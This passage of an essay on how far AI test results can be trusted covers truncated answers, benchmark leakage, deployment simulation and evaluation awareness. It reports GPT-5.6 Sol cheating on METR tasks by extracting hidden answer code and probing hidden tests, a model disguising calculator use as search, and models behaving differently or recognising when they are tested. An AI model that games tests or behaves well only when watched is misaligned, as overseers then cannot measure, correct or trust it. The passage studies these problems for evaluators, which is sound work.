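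An ordinary accuracy score counts an unfinished answer as wrong. Repeating the problems at the same token limit would probably cut off most of the same answers, so the useful test is to raise the limit. Yang and Hou raised it to 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek, which gave every output room to finish. Of the five answers that had been cut off, three were now right and two were wrong. They did not rerun the mathematics problems with Qwen, so nobody knows how many of its 49 unfinished answers would have been correct. If all of them were, Qwen's accuracy would rise by almost 11 percentage points.

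That can affect which family of models looks better. A program that checked the answers by fixed rules put Qwen 7.9 points ahead. Yang and Hou then had three language models re-examine answers that the program might have rejected by mistake. Accepting the answers that all three judged correct put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead. But the panel reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected outputs and only 24 of Qwen's 77, mainly because so many of Qwen's were unfinished. If 32 of the 49 were correct and nothing else changed, Qwen would be ahead again.

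A further test could therefore settle what Qwen would do with a higher token limit, and it would take little compute. Whether to count an unfinished answer as a failure is a separate decision. If a product stops every answer at 2,048 tokens, an unfinished solution is useless to its customers, and the low score is accurate for that product. For someone who wants to know which problems Qwen can solve, the 49 unfinished outputs are closer to missing data than to failures.

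### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The assumption that the model attempted the task as set is harder to deal with. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another case, it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

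The estimate depends on what METR does with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure is roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

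Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, cheats successfully in six runs and solves the task honestly in three of the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 75% if the six runs are discarded. The 75% figure would be a fair estimate of the model's honest ability if it cheated at random. But if it cheated only when honest work was going to fail, its honest success rate would be 30%, less than half that estimate. A thousand runs under the same instructions would estimate the same three rates more precisely.

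The decision that a test informs can rule out some ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated. Someone who wants to know which tasks the model will complete as instructed should count cheating as failure. Counting it as success mostly measures how easily the model can get around the checks, and skill at finding hidden test files isn't evidence that it could do seven weeks of software work. No scoring rule is enough to measure what the model can do honestly, because the runs in which it cheated don't show whether it would have succeeded without cheating.

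A different test would help here. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Testers could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the same tasks again. This would give them the missing data if the model then made honest attempts, but not if it found new loopholes.

METR still assessed the risk, using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That evidence depends on different auxiliary assumptions, so the loopholes in METR's tasks don't undermine it.

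The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks help with the shortage of evidence at the top of the range, but scoring the open-ended ones depends on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own staff judged none of the results useful.

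### What the model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability in terms of trying. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and a harness, in which the model reliably succeeds at X across a range of tasks when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X.

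"Trying" in this sense doesn't require inner effort or intention. One test for it is to change the input and see what happens to the output. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add if the answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when "plus" replaces the "+" sign. If an earlier instruction told the model to answer 57 to everything, it will still answer the original question correctly, but its answer won't change when 23 becomes 24. Its correct answer is a coincidence and provides no evidence that it can add.

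To apply the definition, testers decide in advance how to tell whether the model is trying, run many tasks under several sets of conditions, and discard every run in which it wasn't trying. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining runs under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. A failed run therefore counts against the capability only if the model was trying, and even then it may only show that the conditions were bad.

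On this account, Astra's score in the adapter shows that it can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, and its lower score in the Standard harness is not evidence that it can't. Qwen's unfinished answers look like real attempts under poor conditions, so testers should raise the limit before drawing a conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs were attempts at something other than the task, so the procedure excludes them, which leads to the 71-hour estimate and its very wide interval. Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

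The definition also makes it much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. One set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds shows that it can do something, but to show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every prompt and harness they haven't tried. This is a problem for safety claims, which are often claims that a model can't do something dangerous. Harding and Sharadin allow for narrower claims about what a model can do as deployed, where the developer fixes most of the conditions. For example, a model behind a perfect content filter would keep its general ability to write hate speech, but its users could never get any.

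The account has trouble with a model trained so effectively that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the difficulty and suggest requiring that the model have some reasonably probable course of action that would lead to success.

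"It wasn't really trying" could also become an excuse for any failure, much as astronomers could blame an unseen planet for any odd orbit. Deciding in advance how to test whether the AI was trying reduces that risk. But the input-changing test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text changes the correct output.

### Reading passes and failures

People readily see minds in machines, so some researchers recommend a more general safeguard. They would not count a model's behaviour as evidence of a cognitive ability without some theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as the model having symbol grounding, a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, calls this the overattribution heuristic and finds it in work by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and by Gary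 Marcus.

In its crudest form, the heuristic is that a pass never raises credence in the ability but a failure lowers it. This is incoherent. Suppose a tester's credence is 0.5, and a pass would leave it there but a failure would lower it to 0.3. Her average credence after the test, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, would then be below 0.5, so she should have lowered her credence before the test.

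Rushing thinks the heuristic's defenders mean something more careful. Let H be the claim that the model has the ability, E that it passes the test and A that it has the theoretical feature. Rushing states the heuristic as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). A pass on its own is no evidence of the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the feature is present, a pass is evidence for the ability.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If the feature is absent, a failure is evidence against the ability.
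4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). After a pass, learning that the feature is present raises credence in the ability further.

Rushing proves that these conditions, though each looks reasonable, together imply P(A | not E) > P(A | E). Someone who follows the heuristic must think the feature is more likely after a failure than after a pass.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that, if the feature (here, symbol grounding) is present, credence in the ability is 0.9 after a pass and 0.6 after a failure, and that if it is absent, credence is 0.3 after a pass and 0.1 after a failure. The first condition requires the overall credence to be the same after either result, say 0.4. The overall credence is an average of the credences with and without the feature, weighted by how likely the feature is. After a pass, the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.4 only if the feature has a probability of about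 0.17. After a failure, the average of 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.4 only if the feature has a probability of 0.6. So failing the test makes symbol grounding more than three times as likely as passing it would. Rushing's example is a trash can, which on this reasoning becomes more likely to have symbol grounding when it fails to answer questions.

The heuristic conflicts with what its defenders believe about causes. They think the feature helps produce the ability and that the ability produces the behaviour. If so, good behaviour should be at least some evidence for both.

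A weaker version is that passes provide very little evidence, rather than none. Rushing argues that this faces a dilemma. If a pass raises credence in the ability by a small amount ε, credence after a pass exceeds credence after a failure by ε divided by the probability of failure. When that difference is close to zero, the absurd result returns in most cases. The difference can be larger only if failure is very improbable, meaning that sophisticated behaviour is common. Rushing finds this implausible for the world at large. It is more plausible for current language models, nearly all of which can write fluent answers, and passing a test that nearly every model passes is weak evidence of anything further.

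A person can consistently ignore behaviour altogether only by being certain that the feature is absent and that the ability is impossible without it. But then no test result could ever change their mind.

Rushing's alternative is to consider the different causal models that might explain the behaviour and give each a credence. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the candidate models, then

P(H | E) = P(H | E, M₁)P(M₁ | E) + P(H | E, M₂)P(M₂ | E) + …

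The same formula works for a failure, with "not E" in place of E. Each result changes the probabilities of the explanations, which in turn change the credence in the ability. Unexpected behaviour can also count against a theory of how cognition works. If a theory implies that a model can't deceive, it should lose support if the model does.

This gives testers a way to decide how much a result counts against each assumption, which Duhem's argument leaves open. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 could have meant that the model was bad at unfamiliar puzzles or that the harness was erasing its memory. Only the second explanation predicted a large improvement when OpenAI restored the memory, so the improvement strongly favoured it. OpenAI had found that explanation by reading some of the model's attempts.

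## Coverage: from tested situations to untested ones

A tester with a reliable grader, a sound set-up and plenty of runs can accurately measure the failure rate in the situations she tries. But users will put the model in other situations, where the rate may be different.

### A rate depends on the mix of situations

In discussing their estimates for overlong answers, Eshra and colleagues point out that a failure probability depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts, meaning how often each kind of prompt comes up. Suppose the file-handling agent wrongly deletes files in 0.1% of sandboxed sessions and in 2% of sessions with full access. In a test where 5% of sessions have full access, it fails in about 0.2% of sessions. If customers give it full access in 40% of sessions, the same agent fails in about 0.9% of their sessions.

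A tester who knows the customers' mix can correct for this with importance-sampling weights, but only if her test included some full-access runs to reweight.

Let u be the share of deployment that resembles nothing in the test. Let p₁ be the failure rate in the familiar situations and p₂ the rate in the unfamiliar ones. The overall rate is

p = (1 − u)p₁ + u·p₂.

Testing has shown that p₁ is at most b, but p₂ could be anything from 0 to 1. So

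0 ≤ p ≤ (1 − u)b + u.

After 1,000 independent clean runs, b is 0.3%. If u is 5%, the upper limit on the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. A million clean runs of the same kind would lower b to 0.0003% and the overall limit to 5.0003%, but more runs of that kind could never bring the limit below 5%.

Sixty clean runs from the unfamiliar 5% of sessions would help far more. They would put a limit of about 4.9% on p₂, and the overall limit would drop from 5.3% to about 0.5%. (Two separate 95% limits now have to hold at once, so confidence in the combined one may be as low as 90%.)

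The upper limit assumes the agent fails every time it meets something unfamiliar, which is rarely believable. Someone who thinks unfamiliar sessions are at most ten times as risky as familiar ones gets an overall limit of about 0.4%. But the thousand runs provide no evidence for the factor of ten, so she needs some other reason to believe it. She also needs an estimate of u, but there are no real sessions to count before release.

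Sometimes tests leave out an entire part of the system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Any tool that changes something returns an invented response, so the simulation doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects. Running more batches wouldn't reveal faults in those areas, and Nubank bases its deployment decisions on live evaluation as well as simulation.

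### The lookup table

A program could consist of a table of every benchmark item and its correct answer. It would score 100% however often the benchmark was repeated, but return nothing for any other input. To infer an ability from a score, we have to assume that whatever produced the right answers would also answer other items correctly. The score alone can't support that assumption, because the table and a capable model could get the same score.

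Unlike Goodman's predicates, the table is easy to expose with a few new items. A model that is partly a lookup table is harder to recognise. If it has memorised the answers to 40% of the items and can solve half of the others, it scores 70%. It would score 50% on new items, but more runs on the old ones would only confirm the 70%.

### What a wider claim requires

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines external validity as whether the support for a claim extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and ways of working involved in the system's use. A test of the file-handling agent lacks construct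 validity if it measures a trained habit when the claim is about respect for the user's authority, and it lacks external validity if the agent behaves well in the test folders but badly in customers' folders.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% used only easily obtained data for their items, and another 27% used some. Relying on such data can bias a test in ways its users don't notice. For example, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

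*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats a wider claim as a conclusion that follows from the score plus additional assumptions. It divides the argument into steps, each with its own conditions. The table applies the main steps to the file-handling agent.

| Step | Claim about the agent | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would do as well in new scenarios drawn in the same way | The scenarios are independent of the agent, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
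| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other tests of file handling | Performance is stable across related tasks and distributions, and one scoring measure is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It is careful with files in general | The task captures the essentials of careful file handling, the scenarios represent its main varieties, and the score reflects success |
| Theorisation | It respects the user's authority | A plausible theory explains this trait and how it relates to others, and the test samples the behaviour that the theory links to it |
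| Decision | The company should release it | The decision rule reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

More runs help with only one of these conditions, having enough scenarios. The lookup table fails the first condition because its maker built it from the test items. Random sampling from a defined set of tasks is the most direct way to meet the second, but only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it even in part.

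When a condition fails, a narrower claim may still hold. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, using the original collection method. Established models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs were collected, rather than to years of tuning to the old photographs, because the drop was smaller for newer models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* concludes that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how often a model is right.

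Rankings of AI agents appear to be less stable. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings varied from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. At 0.32, the top agent on one benchmark could easily be mediocre on another.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful. Such cases show that external validity can fail, but not how often it does.

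### Leaked items and tuning

A well-designed test can also lose its value as evidence later. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "benchleaking", the test items get into a model's training data. In "benchmaxxing", developers optimise a model for a benchmark without seeing its test items.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect of leaks by deliberately causing them. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% for the first. It scored 40% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 22% for the first, but the two copies scored the same on another competition.

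After training on every AIME problem three times, the model still failed most of them, so a score well below 100% doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61%, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which copy had seen the answers.

Other methods can detect leaks more directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports audits in which an agent stated hidden test requirements, which nobody had given it, in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor never did this. The agent kept following those requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them, which a model working only from the task description would have no reason to do. The paper also describes prompting four publicly available base models (models that have had only their initial training) with a few items from each of 20 benchmarks and letting them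 continue the text. Some wrote out other items from the same benchmark, including the answer options and answers.

To correct for leaks, the paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which marks every leaked item as wrong and leaves the total number of items unchanged. If a model gets 70 of 100 items right, and 20 of those 70 had leaked, its Anti-Hack score is 50. The model would probably have solved some of the 20 without the leak, so if the search found every leaked item, its clean score would have been between 50 and 70. Testing the model on new items of the same kind and difficulty would narrow the range.

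Like a grader's errors, leaks can cancel out when people compare models. According to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), if all models have memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, their scores rise together and their ranking stays the same.

Tuning is harder to measure, because a tuned model may really be good at the kind of item it was tuned for. In the planning track of one competition for AI agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* found that scores averaged 11.3 points lower on private items than on public ones. Tuning to the public items could explain the gap, but so could harder private items. New items in the same format expose memorised answers, but they don't show whether the skill carries over to other formats. In the table above, leaks undermine the generalisation step, and tuning mainly undermines extrapolation.

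### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to the version of the model the tester used. Michaelov and colleagues point out that companies do not always announce changes to their models, and that a hosted product's hidden instructions or filters can change while the underlying model stays the same. They know of no provider of closed models that lets users choose an exact version, keeps old versions available and gives assurances about both. Once a company retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

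Rates can change a lot from one model to the next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for how often an automated grader flagged ChatGPT's replies in real use. For hateful content, the rate per 100,000 replies was 11.4 with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Anyone who relied on the GPT-5.2 figure after the switch to GPT-5.4 would have underestimated the rate by more than half.

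Rates also changed while the model's name stayed the same. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. They caution that OpenAI adjusted the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and other settings during deployments. The users' requests may have changed too. A rate measured in the first week of a deployment may therefore be out of date by the tenth.

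### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

The most direct way to improve coverage is to take test situations from real use. Williams and colleagues do this with a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI used the same method to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns.

OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Graders with fixed instructions then count the known kinds, and the resulting rates are the forecast. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by having the same graders measure these rates in real traffic.

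The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they improved the method after the model's release.

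OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. It also compares the simulation with OpenAI's older approach, which tests new models on difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. Of the 13 comparable rates that later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 and the difficult prompts for 7. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparable rates, the gap was smaller, with 20 correct predictions from the simulation and 16 from the difficult prompts.

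A simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the old model, forecast its rates about as well as the simulation did. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average, so the results did not support the researchers' main hypothesis that it would be more accurate. The simulation did better in the categories whose rates changed most.

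The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations in the simulator. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A forecast can therefore be wrong even when it uses the right conversations, if the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones.

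The harassment forecasts show a steadier error. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, and the real rates were nearly twice as high each time, at 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. If the same were true for GPT-5.6 Sol, its real rate would be about 16 per 100,000, rather than the forecast 8.6. The error may be smaller now, since OpenAI has replaced the sampling software it suspects caused most of the mismatch.

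Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When the second model had no extra information, a model trying to tell the real session from the simulated one was wrong only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

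Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate graders, some of which need to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, for which testers would need the rare-event methods described earlier. The forecasts also hold only for the mix of conversations in the sample. If a new model comes with a new tool, no old conversation will contain requests to use it. Those requests belong to the untested share u, which replaying another million old conversations won't reduce.

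### Why engineers can go beyond their tests

All induction goes beyond its sample, in engineering as well as in AI testing. Engineers can approve a bridge without driving every possible lorry over it because they have a theory of which differences between lorries matter. Mechanics implies that a lorry's weight and how it is distributed affect the bridge, and that the colour of its paint doesn't. It also implies that a beam which safely carries ten tonnes will carry seven in the same position. Engineers know roughly where the theory stops applying, and they post a weight limit to keep traffic within the range they have checked.

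Some AI systems have similar support. Mukundan and colleagues cite software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and produces visible signs, so there is a biological reason to expect the software to work on new patients' photographs. The researchers would still limit its use to what the evidence supports. Using it to decide on treatment in a particular clinic would need further validation, because the patients and photograph quality may differ from those in the test.

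A general-purpose language model has only part of this support. Copies of a fixed version are identical, unlike steel beams. Random sampling works as well for AI models as for anything else, provided that deployment matches the population sampled. A method like deployment simulation can also build up a record of forecasts and outcomes, which gives reason to trust its next forecast about as much as the accuracy of its earlier ones justifies.

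Testers lack a theory of which differences between situations matter. Nobody had a theory predicting that gpt-oss-20b would get the juggling problem wrong with the fraction 2/7 in particular, and success with the fractions on either side would not have guaranteed success with 2/7. So a tester can't assume that a situation is safe because it lies between two that she has tested.

An operator can still restrict use, as the engineers did with their weight limit. If most of the unfamiliar sessions involve full access to a user's files, blocking full access might reduce u from 5% to 1%. The upper limit on the overall failure rate would then drop from 5.3% to about 1.3% without any more testing, though customers could no longer use the system for tasks that need full access.

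## Evaluation awareness: when behaviour depends on being tested

Even if a tester covered every kind of situation that users create, her runs would still differ from deployment in being tests. If a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested, its failure rate in tests may not hold in otherwise identical sessions with real users.

### A world that behaves when watched

Kukla's recipe gave any theory a rival by supposing that the theory holds only when someone is looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle Stanford dismisses such rivals because they threaten every belief equally. They cast as much doubt on the belief that the kitchen is still there when everyone has left it as they do on the theory.

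The dismissal is reasonable for planets, because nothing we know about them suggests that they could respond to an astronomer's absence. It is weaker for a language model, because the tester's text is part of the model's input and can change its output. That text may mention scoring, or describe an office with suspiciously tidy files. Human volunteers can also change their behaviour when they guess an experiment's purpose. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two problems.

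Evidence can also count against this rival, unlike Kukla's. Nobody can observe what the world does when unobserved, but a developer can read the records of what a model did for users who weren't testing it. The underdetermination is therefore transient, at least if the model doesn't also respond to signs that someone will read the records.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean behaviour that depends on cues correlated with testing, as this section does. Many other researchers use the term for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. "Recognition" is a better word for that ability, because a model could recognise a test and behave no differently.

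### What compliance can identify

Santos-Grueiro asks what an evaluator can infer about a model whose behaviour may depend on being tested. A hypothesis θ about the model specifies its policy π(a | h, z) for every possible interaction. The policy gives the probability of each response a, given the history h of the interaction so far and any cue z correlated with testing. The theorem has three premises.

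1. Testing is finite. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a limited set of histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include some on which the model's responses depend on the cue.
3. The set of hypotheses is rich enough to contain two, θ and θ′, whose policies agree in all the tested histories and differ in some untested ones.

θ and θ′ therefore give every possible set of test results the same probability. The probability of a test conversation depends on the evaluator's messages, the cues present and the model's responses. All of these have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so no analysis of the results can tell the hypotheses apart. If the model complies with every rule during testing, the evaluator learns only that it is one of the models that would comply in those tests.

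Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, the safe path always has guardrails. In deployment, only half the layouts have them. The first agent avoids the lava everywhere, while the second takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The paper also presents a small language model whose behaviour depends on an explicit evaluation signal, to prove that such models can exist.

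Another million episodes with guardrails would not have distinguished the two agents. One or two layouts without guardrails would have been enough, because the second agent must have failed in nearly 97% of them. The theorem applies to a fixed set of tests, but a tester who suspects a particular cue can change the tests to remove it. Other rival hypotheses will still remain, as they do after any finite number of measurements.

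The proof depends almost entirely on the third premise. The date-careful agent, which leaves files alone until 2030, satisfies that premise without recognising that it is being tested. The cue matters because it makes the rival hypothesis more credible. People had no reason to believe in a date-careful agent, but they know that tests often look different from real use and that training can make a model sensitive to such differences.

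Tests can still find failures and measure how common they are under the conditions tested. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless, that benchmarks are flawed by design or that a compliant model is probably deceptive. A model's behaviour can also depend on being tested without any intention on the model's part. A model that has overfitted to the format of its tests, and does worse when the format changes, satisfies Santos-Grueiro's premises as well as one that pursues an aim.

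### What an evaluator can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that the evaluator limits what testing can show. Any agent, whether a person, a model or a scoring program, treats some inputs alike because it can't tell them apart. Its "partition" sorts all inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. Often neither agent is at least as sharp as the other, because each can tell apart some inputs that the other can't.

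The argument uses an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. If the model can't tell apart two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to give both the same reply. That reply can't match both inputs, so the model fails on at least one. A model that can tell apart everything the evaluator can has the information it needs to pass every time, whether or not it notices further differences. Passing therefore shows that the model can tell apart at least everything the evaluator can, but not whether it can tell apart more. Mahran proves that no other test this evaluator could grade would establish more about what the model can tell apart.

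A small example has 20 possible inputs, each a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer. One model also reads the reasoning and another doesn't, but both can pass with the same replies, so the judge can't tell them apart. A third model misreads every 8 as a 3, so it must fail on either the 8s or the 3s.

Adding a second judge that reads only the reasoning raises the minimum ability a model needs to pass. A model that passes with both judges has shown that it can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. But a model that fails may have missed the flaw, or may have noticed it and not acted on it.

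The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model's reply must depend only on what it perceives of the current input, with no memory of earlier tests. Each input must have an acceptable reply, and the evaluator must test every input, which is impossible for a language model. Mahran also assumes that a model can either always or never tell two inputs apart, although real models confuse similar inputs only some of the time.

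A model whose replies are partly random may pass by luck on two inputs that it can't tell apart, but the chance of passing both is at most one in four. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing all ten trials is at most one in 1,024. Here more runs of the same test do strengthen the conclusion, but it is still only a lower bound.

A model can also discriminate between inputs without being competent. A program that copies its input back passes the echo test but can't solve anything. The proof shows that a sharper model has enough information to pass as a less sharp one, but it doesn't show that any real model would do so or could work out the right replies.

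The argument matters most for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. To infer this from a failed test, a tester has to assume that the model would have used the ability if it had one. Mahran calls this cooperation. Harding and Sharadin similarly require that the model be trying, but they place the difficulty in the testing conditions. On Mahran's account, better prompts can't remove the difficulty if the model behaves exactly as a weaker one would. The match isn't always exact, since researchers have recovered abilities that models had been trained not to show, sometimes by changing only the prompt.

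Santos-Grueiro's and Mahran's papers are both preprints, though the central proofs are short enough for a reader to check.

### How well models recognise tests

Neither proof shows how often models recognise tests in practice. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the interaction seemed to come from a benchmark or a live product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

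The study reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

Some of this may come from superficial differences between the two sets. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest showed agents at work. A model that labelled every chat a test would get an AUROC of about 0.60. That is well below the lowest score, so the models must have used other information too.

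The model that wrote a transcript also affects the result. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, all six rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A study that takes its real conversations from one company's models and its tests from another's may therefore measure differences in style. Using a fixed set of questions also lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model.

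Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models recognise unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked directly probably won't do so without being asked. But they acknowledge that this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. This is Mahran's assumption of cooperation again. A high score shows that a model can tell many tests from real use, but a low score may mean either that it can't or that it didn't answer as well as it could.

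Other studies count how often models mention a test in their written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in one kind of test, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training (both cited by Li and colleagues). Apollo has also found related reasoning in OpenAI's o3 after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, so a model can learn about tests without its developer intending it.

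A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this recognition inside six open models. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then measured where other prompts fell along it. At each model's best layer, this separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Benchmark questions and users' messages also differ in style and subject, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

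The same models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention it. The internal measure was poor at predicting which answers would mention it, with a correlation always below 0.19. For most of the models, a randomly chosen direction predicted this about as well.

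Feng and colleagues found much higher rates of explicit recognition, between 12.6% and 51.8%, in their main experiments with reasoning models on safety benchmarks. Both studies included Olmo 3 models. The rate depends on the prompts and on what the grader counts as a mention.

### From recognition to different behaviour

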